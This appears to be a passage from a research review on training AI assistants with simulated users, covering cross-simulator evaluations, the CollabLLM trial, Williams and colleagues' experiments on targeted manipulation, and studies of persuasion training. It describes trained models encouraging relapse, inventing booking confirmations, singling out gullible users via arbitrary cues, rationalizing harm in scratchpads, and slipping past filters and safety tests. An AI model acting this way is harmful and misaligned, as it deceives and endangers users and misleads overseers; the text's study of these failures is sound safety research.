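Scores are directly comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator has the highest score in every row. With the second fine-tuned simulator, which was new to all the assistants, it scores 6 points higher than the next best.

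The assistants trained with role-play fell behind with the two fine-tuned simulators, but they still did much better than the untrained assistant. Training with simple role-play raised the score with the first fine-tuned simulator from 60.9 to 72.9. This 12-point gain is about three-fifths of the 20-point gain on the simulator used in training.

Yet people saw no improvement in this assistant. A likely reason is that the cross-simulator test changed the simulated user but kept the same judges. Two language models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, provided both the training rewards and the scores in the table. An assistant that has learned to write what these two models score highly, such as complete drafts under tidy headings, will do well whichever simulator it talks to. On WildBench, which used different judges, the same assistant gained only a little. A cross-simulator test needs new judges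 as well as a new simulated user to be strong evidence of how people will respond.

### Exploitation or narrow practice

Suh and colleagues take the results of the role-play-trained assistants as a sign that these assistants had optimized for behaviour peculiar to their simulators, but their table gives some reason to doubt that this was exploitation. If the simple role-played user had a quirk that earned easy reward, an assistant trained with that user for thousands of conversations should score better with it than an assistant that had not trained with it. The first scored 88.5 and the second 88.7. In the other two role-play rows, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator did slightly better than the one trained on that row's simulator.

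The assistant trained with role-played users, who are cooperative and predictable, so it had little practice with people who withhold information or phrase things ambiguously. This would explain why it did worse with simulators that behave this way. Both assistants might have found the same trick separately, and scores near the top of the judges' scale could hide a small advantage, but lack of practice is a simpler explanation and fits the numbers at least as well.

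The improved versions of role-play support this reading. Real first messages and varied personalities expose the assistant to more kinds of conversation, while the same assistant model goes on playing the user. With the first fine-tuned simulator, these additions raised the score from 72.9 to 80.3, most of the way to 82.5. With the second, they closed less than half of the gap, so variety of this kind was only part of what was missing. (One of the personalities was impatient, which may also have made the user harder to please.)

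The editing result from Wang and colleagues looks more like exploitation than narrow practice, because training left the policy worse than before. Narrow practice normally produces a smaller gain, although it can also make a policy forget things it used to do well. The falling scores in *LOGIGEN* are an intermediate case, in which the agent lost some of the ability it had gained. Nobody has shown whether this happened because the agent was extracting hints from its simulated customer or because it grew used to one way of talking.

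If gains fail to carry over because the policy practiced with too narrow a range of users, training it with more varied users should fix the problem. If the policy is exploiting a particular fault, such as the user giving away the answer, variety helps only when some of the added users lack that fault. Reading the policy's conversations with its training simulator would often show which problem it has, since requests for hints or undeserved praise from the user should be visible there.

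### Larger simulators and longer conversations

Using a bigger model to play the user may train a slightly better assistant, but the benefit is not clear. With Suh and colleagues' best version of role-play, the assistant met 57.7% of the WildBench requirements. When they replaced the model playing the user with a newer Qwen model of the same size, 14 billion parameters, the assistant met 57.5%. With a 32-billion-parameter version, it met 59.2%. The assistant trained with the 32-billion version won 53.3% of its comparisons with the one trained with the new 14-billion version, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

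Size helped the fine-tuned simulators more than those that only played a role. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, with most of the improvement between 14 and 32 billion. The larger simulators were also better at predicting what real users had written. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model playing a role writes more fluently without becoming more like a user, while a stronger model trained on real messages copies them more closely. Their explanation agrees with the earlier finding that more capable models are not reliably better at simulating users.

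Some easily computed measures of realism predicted the assistant's quality better than others. Assistants tended to be better when they were trained on simulators whose messages were close to real users' messages in meaning and varied in length as real ones do. They also tended to be better when the simulator ended conversations where real users had ended them, which the role-played simulators almost never did. Matching people's capitalization or average word length was not related to the assistant's quality in this way. The comparison covers only a handful of simulators, so developers can use it for hints about what to check, but they still need to test the assistant.

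Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator with the one trained on role-play with real first messages. When they were tested with the role-played user, the gap between them stayed about the same at all conversation lengths. With the fine-tuned simulator, both scored lower in longer conversations, and the role-play-trained assistant's score fell faster. People also tended to choose the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator more often in later turns than in earlier ones, though the intervals for single turns are wide.

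One would expect this if errors in the user's messages build up from turn to turn, as in the limit that Wang and colleagues proved. But the simulator scores compare conversations of different lengths rather than follow the same conversations as they continue. A satisfied simulated user can leave early, so long conversations probably include more of the difficult requests. Some of the widening may reflect which conversations last rather than what happens during them.

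### CollabLLM's trial with real users

One earlier trial found that training a model with a role-played user clearly benefited people. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to be a more active partner in writing, coding and maths, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing the user. Suh and colleagues later used CollabLLM's role-play instructions for their own simulators, so the instructions can't explain why the two trials disagree.

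The method rewards a reply for what it leads to. The simulator and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns after the reply, and the reward is the average score of these possible continuations. Each continuation is scored as

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

The task score depends on the job. It may measure how closely the document matches a reference article or whether the code passes its tests. The second term penalizes length, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. A clarifying question adds nothing to the task score by itself, but it can receive a high reward if the answer lets the assistant write the right document two turns later.

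Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for the trial. Each person wrote a document over at least eight turns with one assistant, chosen at random from three: the original model, the original model with instructions to ask questions, and the trained model. Participants rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original and took 10.4% less time. The share who rated their document very good rose from 39.3% to 56.9%. People also took 15.6% less time with the trained model than with the instructed model, which tended to repeat its questions. Training had therefore taught the model something more useful than asking questions whenever possible.

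The trained model had still learned to ask too many questions. On a separate test of question answering, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model, but also in 28% of clear cases, up from 10%. Some participants in the writing trial complained that it asked for information they had already given. A simulated user who patiently answers every question would teach this habit, since an unnecessary question adds only a few tokens to the conversation.

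### Why the two trials disagree

One difference between the two projects is how they rewarded the assistant. Wu and colleagues tied part of the reward to a reference document or a test of the code, and penalized the assistant for length. Suh and colleagues used only the judges' opinion of how helpful the conversation was. Polished formatting can improve a judge's opinion, but an assistant can't easily match an article it has never seen without finding out what the user wants. The role-played user may have been equally unrealistic in both projects but done less harm in Wu and colleagues' project, where the reward was harder to earn without learning what the user wanted.

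The two trials also used different procedures. In the CollabLLM trial, each person spent a whole conversation with one assistant, so a good early question could save them work later. In the other trial, people compared two replies at every turn. They could be judging a question against a finished draft, and the next turn might build on the other assistant's reply. This design gives more precise comparisons, because each person judges both assistants on the same request, but it probably undervalues an assistant that plans ahead.

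The assistants also differed in size, in training algorithm and in the model that played the user. Any of these differences could have contributed, and no experiment has yet varied them one at a time. The CollabLLM trial does show that training with a role-played user can help people.

How well its method works in other settings is less certain. In its own simulated tests, again with GPT-4o-mini as the user, the best editing score of any trained version was 38.5, up from 32.2 for the original model. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-3-4B and tested it with Qwen3-235B as the user, the editing score rose only from 32.2 to 33.1 and the maths score did not change. They used the version that learns from stored conversations, and they had told even the untrained model to ask clarifying questions, which left less to gain.

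Trials of this kind are still rare. Apart from experiments in which people read sales pitches, these two provide most of the direct evidence on whether training with simulated users helps real ones. Both trials collected participants' opinions during the conversation or straight after it, and the participants themselves judged the documents they had written. A policy that had learned to flatter its users could therefore have done well in either trial.

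## How training on simulated feedback produced targeted manipulation

An assistant can earn good ratings from people it harms. Williams and colleagues studied this possibility in November 2024, in the founding experiment on manipulation learned from simulated users. They trained assistants on ratings from simulated users, some or all of whom would reward a harmful reply, and then examined what the assistants had learned.

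### Four settings

The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. The researchers trained it separately in four settings, which they divided into 28 sub-settings.

| Setting | Sub-settings | Turns | Model that rated the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 12, including gambling, smoking and theft | 1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Booking | 4: events, flights, hotels and restaurants | 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
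| Advice | 8, including extreme sports and skipping medication | 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Political questions | 4: liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users | 1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

In the therapy setting, the user describes a harmful habit and is tempted to give in to it. The policy also receives notes on the user's history and character, which stand in for a chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. In the booking setting, the assistant has just looked up a flight, hotel, table or ticket and received an error message that the user cannot see.

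In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to do something risky. After the policy's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and a random draw based on that estimate determines whether they do. The user then reports how it went, and the policy replies again. In the political setting, the user asks for the policy's opinion in a way that reveals their own.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations. Training never used the same opening twice, so the policy had to learn general habits rather than memorize good answers.

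In three of the settings, the same model served as policy and rater, so the policy was trained to get high ratings from a copy of its original version. In the advice setting, Williams and colleagues found that model too unrealistic as a rater and used GPT-4o-mini instead.

### The training loop

The rater takes the user's point of view and scores each reply from 1 to 10. It doesn't give a single number, because a language model assigns a probability p(k) to every possible score k. The reward is the average of the scores, weighted by those probabilities:

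r = Σ k × p(k), summed over k = 1, 2, …, 10.

A rater that puts 50% on a score of 8 and 50% on a score of 9 therefore gives a reward of 8.5.

The policy trained with KTO, which needs thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Real users leave such labels only occasionally, and the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to do the same. The researchers therefore worked the labels out from the ratings. Each round had four steps:

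1. The current policy held one conversation from each of a sample of openings, 160 per environment.
2. The simulated user rated the policy's replies.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes 10 of each, and the other 140 played no part in the update.
4. The policy made one pass of KTO training on the labelled replies.

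The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then evaluated the highest-rated version, because a developer who wanted satisfied users would probably have released it. They also tried a simpler method that only imitates the best conversations. It gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, which suggests that the feedback, rather than KTO, was responsible for what the policy learned.

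### What the assistant learned

In the first runs, every user was gameable, meaning that the policy could win a good rating by harmful means. The ratings rose in all four settings:

| Setting | Average rating before training | Average rating after training | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.30 | 8.61 | Encourage the harmful habit |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 | Hide the error, often by inventing a successful booking |
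| Advice | 8.35 | 9.50 | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 | Agree with the user, however extreme the view |

Before training, the policy behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The policy learned them without being shown examples. Random variation made some of its replies slightly more agreeable, and the ratings reinforced those replies.

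In one therapy conversation, a chef recovering from heroin addiction asked about using the drug again before a food critic's visit, and the trained policy called it a great idea. In an advice conversation, a transplant patient was thinking of skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, and the policy replied that one missed dose would not make a huge difference. When the patient skipped it and reported feeling wonderful, the policy expressed delight. The policy also praised Stalin when asked about force in politics.

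A booking assistant told a couple planning an anniversary dinner that their table was confirmed, when it had failed to reserve one. At other times it questioned whether the customer really wanted to go, or kept asking for more details as though nothing had gone wrong. The false confirmation works only because the rating comes before the dinner. A later remedy, hindsight feedback, builds on the idea that a rating given afterwards would expose the lie.

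The booking policy's instructions prohibited giving ticket details without a successful lookup, so the lie broke an explicit rule. But they also made this tactic easier to find by stating that the user could not see error messages and would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. The policy only had to learn to use this against the customer. The rater's instructions added that the user "doesn't like errors".

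Training aimed to raise the ratings, but they are a poor measure of harm. In the advice setting, they rose by little more than a point because they were already high. The harm showed up in the share of users who went ahead with the risky act, which increased greatly. In the other settings, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and scored how harmful or deceptive the policy had been.

### Targeting 2% of users

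Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many people who confide in a therapy chatbot would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement to relapse, so they repeated the therapy runs with a mixture of gameable and ordinary users. The two kinds of user rewarded different responses. In the overspending conversations, for instance, the rater's instructions described a gameable user as wanting the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend, and an ordinary user as wanting it to advise against overspending.

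The notes on the users differed too. Claude gave gameable users character traits suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave ordinary users traits suggesting that they made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to act harmfully with them while still giving the others appropriate advice. One example used two almost identical versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and wife and wanted to control his temper. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the policy offered to help him look for the causes of his anger. When they said he believed the chatbot was infallible, the policy blamed his staff and family and advised him to yell at them more often.

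The average ratings show why training favoured this split:

| Policy | Rating from gameable users | Rating from ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

A policy that encouraged everyone's bad habits would please the 2% and infuriate the rest. To please both, it has to tell them apart.

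The average rating across all users in the 2% run rose from about 6.74 to 7.13, and ordinary users accounted for nearly nine-tenths of that rise. A developer would see a modest, broad improvement in satisfaction, which may well have been real for most users. Gameable users' ratings rose only about half as much as in the run where everyone was gameable, so the policy had not exploited them as fully as it could have.

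The way the training loop selects examples may help explain how so few users could have so much influence. In the published pseudocode, the loop ranks all conversations together and uses only the top and bottom sixteenths. Gameable users gave the original policy much lower ratings than other users did, so their conversations would often have landed in the bottom sixteenth. If all of them had, 2% of the users would have supplied 32% of the thumbs-down examples. When the policy happened to encourage one of these users, the high rating could have put that conversation in the top sixteenth.

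### Recognizing users without the label

The word "gullible" practically announces that a user is easy to please. At the suggestion of reviewers, Williams and colleagues replaced it with four other kinds of cue, this time with half of the users gameable:

| Difference between gameable and ordinary users | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notes implying a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others | The policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the gullibility notes |
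| No notes, but clear differences in the first message | It also learned faster |
| No notes, and only subtle differences in the first message | It had trouble after one message and did better after two |
| No notes, and identical first messages | It used the user's second message and often misjudged who was gameable |

In the last two cases, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and so were 20% of those with ordinary users.

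The colour result shows that the policy did not need to understand vulnerability. A lucky red armband worked as well as a gullible personality as a cue, because it was paired with a certain pattern of ratings. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" even slowed training by making the policy more careful at first. They compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Attackers usually create backdoors deliberately, but this one arose from ordinary feedback.

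However, none of these experiments combined rare gameable users with faint cues, which is probably the most realistic case and also the hardest for the policy. In the run with 2% gameable users, the notes separated the two groups cleanly, and the runs with fainter cues had 50% gameable users.

The ratings in the earlier table give a rough idea of how much harder it is. Let q be the probability that a particular user is gameable, given everything the policy can see. Switching from good advice to encouragement gains 8.61 − 4.30 = 4.31 points if the user is gameable and loses 6.79 − 1.42 = 5.37 points if not. Encouragement therefore pays only when

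4.31 q > 5.37 (1 − q), that is, when q is above about 55%.

If half of all users are gameable, a cue that is 1.25 times as common among them as among other users is enough to pass this threshold. If only 2% are gameable, the cue has to be about 61 times as common. The policy that saw identical first messages was far less accurate than that. It treated 75% of gameable users and 20% of other users harmfully. If 2% of users had been gameable, only about 7% of those it treated harmfully would have been gameable, and its average rating would have dropped.

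A policy trained on such a population would presumably become more selective and leave doubtful cases alone. Williams and colleagues also expect the 75% and 20% to change with the proportion of gameable users. An assistant that has a lot of information about its users, from long conversations or a memory, has much more scope for targeting than one given a single message. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll likewise warned that any information a model has about particular users lets it exploit their individual vulnerabilities. Using paid raters is safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

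### Adding safety data

The first remedy was to continue safety training while the policy learned from users. Williams and colleagues used two public datasets of paired replies, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which one reply in each pair is marked as better. They gave the better reply a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down, and added these examples to every round of training.

Adding safety data to the training made little difference, even when it made up 75% of the examples. This is probably because the safety data hardly conflicts with the simulated feedback. The policy can respond well to the general requests in the safety data and still encourage a user whose notes mark them as gameable, which it is still rewarded for in the remaining quarter of the examples.

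### Filtering the training conversations

As a second remedy, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. An outside reader can see that a chatbot should not recommend heroin, whatever the user thinks of the advice. They tried judging with a yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm score with a cutoff of 2. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples.

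Filtering often reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, and no version was clearly best. It failed in two different ways.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harmful behaviour. The booking policy stopped lying about reservations and began talking customers out of making them. One customer wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but had wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After the lookup failed, the filtered policy agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The customer never learned of the error and no longer expected a booking, so they had no reason to give a low rating. The judge could see the failed lookup, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. It still let such replies through, perhaps because each one sounds like reasonable advice on its own.

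In the therapy and political settings, the conversations left after the judge's filtering were much less harmful than the policy's usual output, yet the policy trained on them still became harmful. This is probably because of how the remaining conversations were rated relative to one another. If the judge removes every reply that recommends smoking, a reply that sympathizes with the smoker and criticizes the doctor stays in and gets a higher rating than one that recommends quitting. Training moves the policy toward sympathy, and the policy continues in that direction until it produces replies the judge would have removed. One policy trained on filtered conversations told a truck driver that smoking might be a necessary tool for his job.

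The two failures need different fixes. Running the same judge on the assistant's live replies would probably catch many of the therapy cases, since it detects those, but would do little about the booking assistant. Carroll compared the booking result to whack-a-mole. Each detector removes one form of manipulation, but the incentive remains, and the next form may be harder to detect. After the talk, a listener suggested training a model to identify gameable users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the trained policy could sometimes identify the traits that made a user gameable.

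### Tests that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran three standard safety tests on their trained policies, of the kind a developer would normally run before releasing an assistant. The first two are meant to detect sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. One uses 1,070 quiz questions and measures how much the policy's accuracy shifts when the user offers an opinion about the answer. The other uses requests for feedback on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions, and measures how much the feedback shifts when the user claims, for example, to like the work or to have written it. In the third test, the policy completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Higher scores are worse on all three.

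| Policy | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests gave some warning. Two of the three scores rose by half when every therapy user was gameable, which might have led an attentive developer to investigate. But the policy that targeted 2% of users looked slightly better than the original model, and so did the advice policy. The therapy policy with added safety data was still harmful to therapy users, yet it scored better than the original model on all three tests and had the best quiz and toxicity scores in the table. Anyone who relied on these tests would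 have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The targeted policy probably passed because nothing in the test questions resembled the notes on a gullible user. Adding such notes to the questions would improve the test if the developer knew which notes to add, but nobody would guess a cue as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

Harmful habits carried over to new settings more readily than they changed the test scores. When the advice policy handled bookings, which it had not been trained on, it started lying about reservations, and its average rating was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model. The policy trained on gameable therapy users scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as much as the policy trained on those questions. The spread was uneven, though, and training on bookings slightly lowered the policy's ratings from gameable therapy users.

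*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares leading models in several environments and finds that a model's rank in one does not carry over to the others. A good result on a general test is therefore weak evidence about a particular product. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the policy's conversations with the kinds of user it trained on, which only the developer can do.

### Justifications in the written reasoning

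The policies had learned to reply without writing down any reasoning first. The researchers later gave one of them, trained on therapy conversations with 10% gameable users, a private scratchpad and told it to work out its goals before answering. They wanted to test whether reasoning first would lead it to identify its advice as harmful, but it almost never did.

One user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and worried that exhaustion would cost him his job. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the policy reasoned that he needed the drug to keep working and that a therapist's duty was to make him feel worthy and hopeful. It planned to leave out the drug's negative consequences. When the notes described him as open to other ways of handling stress, the same policy planned to warn him about relapse.

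The researchers then tried to remove every excuse for recommending the drug by describing a user who had never taken it, was wary of it, and would certainly die from it according to thousands of doctors. In most replies, the policy claimed that the doctors were wrong. In one, it misread the notes and reasoned that the user would die without the drug. It advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. The same policy answered no when asked in general terms whether recommending drug use was ever excusable.

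Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. They found a few passages in which the policy wrote openly about exploiting the user, but appeals to the user's well-being were far more common. It's unclear how much the passages reveal, because the scratchpad instructions repeatedly called for a deeper motive behind each motive, which invites dramatic answers, and because a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its reply. It is safer to conclude that reasoning did not restrain the manipulation.

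Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, followed this up with a similar KTO method on the same Llama model. Their policy wrote out its reasoning throughout training. It produced 16 answers to each question, and training used the best and the worst. In one task, it earned reward for recommending an immediate payoff over a larger, later one. The researchers then instructed it to favour the later payoff. The longer it had trained, the less it followed the instruction, and the more it reinterpreted the instruction in its reasoning to fit what it had learned. The same happened with harmful requests and with choices between safe and risky options.

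A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how genuine the reasoning was on a five-point scale, and its score was within one point of a researcher's in 46 of 50 cases. The reasoning increasingly misled small models that monitored it. Part of the effect may come from the test instructions, which asked for the policy's own view before it considered the principles it was supposed to follow. With simpler instructions, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

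Howe and Carroll's work supports the finding about reasoning and extends it to choices that harm nobody. It does not replicate the targeting result, because they rewarded the chosen behaviour directly and had no gameable users for the policy to find.

### Larger models and longer conversations

The harmful behaviour also appeared in models other than Llama. When Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, problematic behaviour increased significantly at all three sizes. They had tuned the training settings less carefully than for Llama, so they regard these results as a lower limit.

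The Gemma-2 runs are evidence against the idea that a somewhat larger model with ordinary safety training would resist learning to manipulate users. They are weaker evidence about the far more capable assistants of 2026. Those assistants might recognize that a user needs protection, but they would also be better at spotting users whose feedback can be gamed and at finding replies that a judge would accept.

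In exploratory runs with conversations of up to 10 turns, the researchers saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns, even though longer conversations give a policy more time to manipulate a user. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of longer conversations.

### Weaknesses written into the instructions

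The most serious objection to the experiment is that the researchers built the weakness into the simulated users. The gameable therapy users rewarded encouragement because their instructions described them as wanting it. Answering a question after the talk, Carroll agreed that the team had set these users up that way. The experiment therefore shows that training finds and exploits such a weakness when it is present, but it doesn't estimate how many real users have it.

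Williams and colleagues reply that the number hardly matters, because a small minority is enough. They give four reasons to expect one:

- Some people like to have their views and plans confirmed.
- People rate a reply before its consequences appear.
- They cannot see everything the assistant does.
- A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

These are good reasons to think that gameable users exist. If 2% of users are gameable, a service with a million users would have 20,000 of them. But the reply holds only if the assistant can also recognize these users, which is much harder when they are rare and the cues are faint. The evidence for targeting is strongest for assistants that keep detailed notes on their users.

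The objection applies to the four settings to different degrees. The booking setting relies on a weakness that all customers share, since none of them can see a failed lookup. It is unrealistic because the lookup always fails. In a real service, errors would be rarer, so lying about them would earn less reward overall, but a customer who believed the lie would have the same reason to give a good rating.

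The researchers admit that the advice setting is the least realistic. Its users always enjoyed the risky act and gave higher ratings afterwards, whereas a real gambler often loses. They suggest, without having tested it, that a policy might learn which users are likely to have a good experience in the short term and encourage only those. In the final version of the paper, they add that this would depend heavily on how predictable such experiences are and on what information the policy has about the user.

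The researchers did not try the trained policies on people either. Repeatedly releasing a harmful assistant to collect ratings would have been expensive and, in a setting like therapy, hard to justify. They instead cite Wen and colleagues, who found a milder version of the problem when people judged the answers.

### Real feedback and newer models

Real users' feedback can also teach a policy unintended behavior, although the best-documented example is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes assistants trained to earn "love" reactions, which people had often given to messages that ended with an affectionate goodbye. The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and 2.8% with aggressive training, and some of the aggressively trained assistant's replies repeated the word over and over. As in the simulated experiment,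 training reinforced a behavior associated with approval, but it did not lead the assistant to deceive anyone or single out vulnerable people.

There is also some circumstantial evidence linking such training to real-world harm. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback or engagement. They think such training could explain the chatbot's behaviour in one of these cases. But these were companion apps, which may attract more people in distress than other chatbots do, so the pattern doesn't show that the training caused the harm.

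Studies of newer models have mostly looked at what an assistant does when its instructions contain a goal that conflicts with the user's interests. *CogManip* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 such goals, for example to steer the user toward a particular option or make the user more dependent. The model shifted toward emotional tactics that weakened the user's resistance, in some cases replacing overt tactics with these more covert ones. Instructions to be objective and respect the user's autonomy tended to reduce the most serious manipulation. The shift to covert tactics resembles the booking assistant's behavior, but here the goal came from a prompt and no training took place.

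*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* reports that the highest rates of manipulation required instructions that explicitly permitted it, which deployed assistants do not usually have. This is reassuring about models as released, but less so about models that keep learning from their users, because the policies in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting were instructed to help the patient and became manipulative anyway.

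None of these results shows how well the learned tactics would work on a person. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success at manipulating people.

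## Whether manipulation learned on simulated audiences works on people

Manipulation learned on simulated users should carry over to people when it exploits a weakness that both share. False booking confirmations and flattery likely do this, while repeating one sentence over and over probably works only on simulators.

Checking these guesses requires showing people what the trained models write. Researchers have trained several models to win over simulated audiences but have tested most of them only on other simulated audiences.

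### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for an audience's approval in three settings. In sales, the model turned an Amazon product description into a sales pitch; in elections, a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech; and in social media, a news article into a post meant to attract likes. Each setting had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou always instructed the model to stay faithful to the source.

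GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. The two biographies printed as examples describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each audience member read two messages, wrote down thoughts about them and chose one.

El and Zou trained two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages for each source text and learns to imitate the one that most of the audience chose. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each audience member thought of the two messages. Training lowers the loss

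L_TFB = L_RFT − λ Σ log π(t_i | a, m_1, m_2), summed over the 20 audience members,

where L_RFT is the loss for imitating the winning message, a is the source text, m_1 and m_2 are the messages, and t_i is what member i wrote about them. The weight λ was 1. Both methods went through the training examples only once, so the models had less opportunity to discover odd weaknesses in the audience than a policy has in live reinforcement learning.

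Each trained model then competed against its original version before the simulated audience:

| Share of contests won against the original model | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

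El and Zou report these results as the difference from 50%. The "6.3% increase in sales" in their summary means Llama's trained version won 56.3% of its contests. It does not mean a shop would sell 6.3% more, because the simulated customer had to buy one of the two products.

### How much misconduct increased

GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct, using a separate question for each type. For "disinformation", it looked for numbers or other quantitative claims missing from the source. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back". GPT-4o's answers matched human labels in 88 of 100 examples.

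| Share of messages with misconduct | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Qwen: populism in elections | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Qwen: disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Qwen: unsafe encouragement in social media | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Qwen: disinformation in social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
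| Llama: misrepresentation in sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Llama: populism in elections | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Llama: disinformation in elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Llama: unsafe encouragement in social media | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Llama: disinformation in social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Misconduct rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the original models. Both exceptions involved Llama on social media, where disinformation fell while the win rate rose.

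The relative increases sound much larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but that is a rise from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation under text feedback, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to dismiss as chance. El and Zou illustrate this disinformation with a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, which one of the two models wrote after training with text feedback. The source article reported at least 78 deaths, and the model wrote that 80 people had died.

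The summary also pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from training Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise came from training it with text feedback. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures (a 7.5% gain, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more unsafe encouragement) come from a single model and method.

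El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more than half of their contests, usually by larger margins. Populism and misrepresentation rose in every case, but the other kinds of misconduct often fell, with decreases in 7 of the 20 comparisons. The details of the simulated audience therefore affect what a model learns, and a model can become more persuasive without becoming less honest.

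Misconduct can also rise without helping a model win. In sales, Qwen had one of the larger relative increases in misrepresentation, but its win rate barely changed. Some of the extra misconduct may be a side effect of fine-tuning rather than something the audience rewarded. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on randomly chosen messages would help distinguish the two explanations.

### The test with people

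El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. In each pair, the original Llama model wrote one pitch and the version trained with text feedback wrote the other. Participants chose the pitch that would make them more likely to buy. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, leaving 38 participants who each judged about half of the pairs.

People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), and the simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to people. The close match is also encouraging for anyone who wants to use simulated audiences in marketing.

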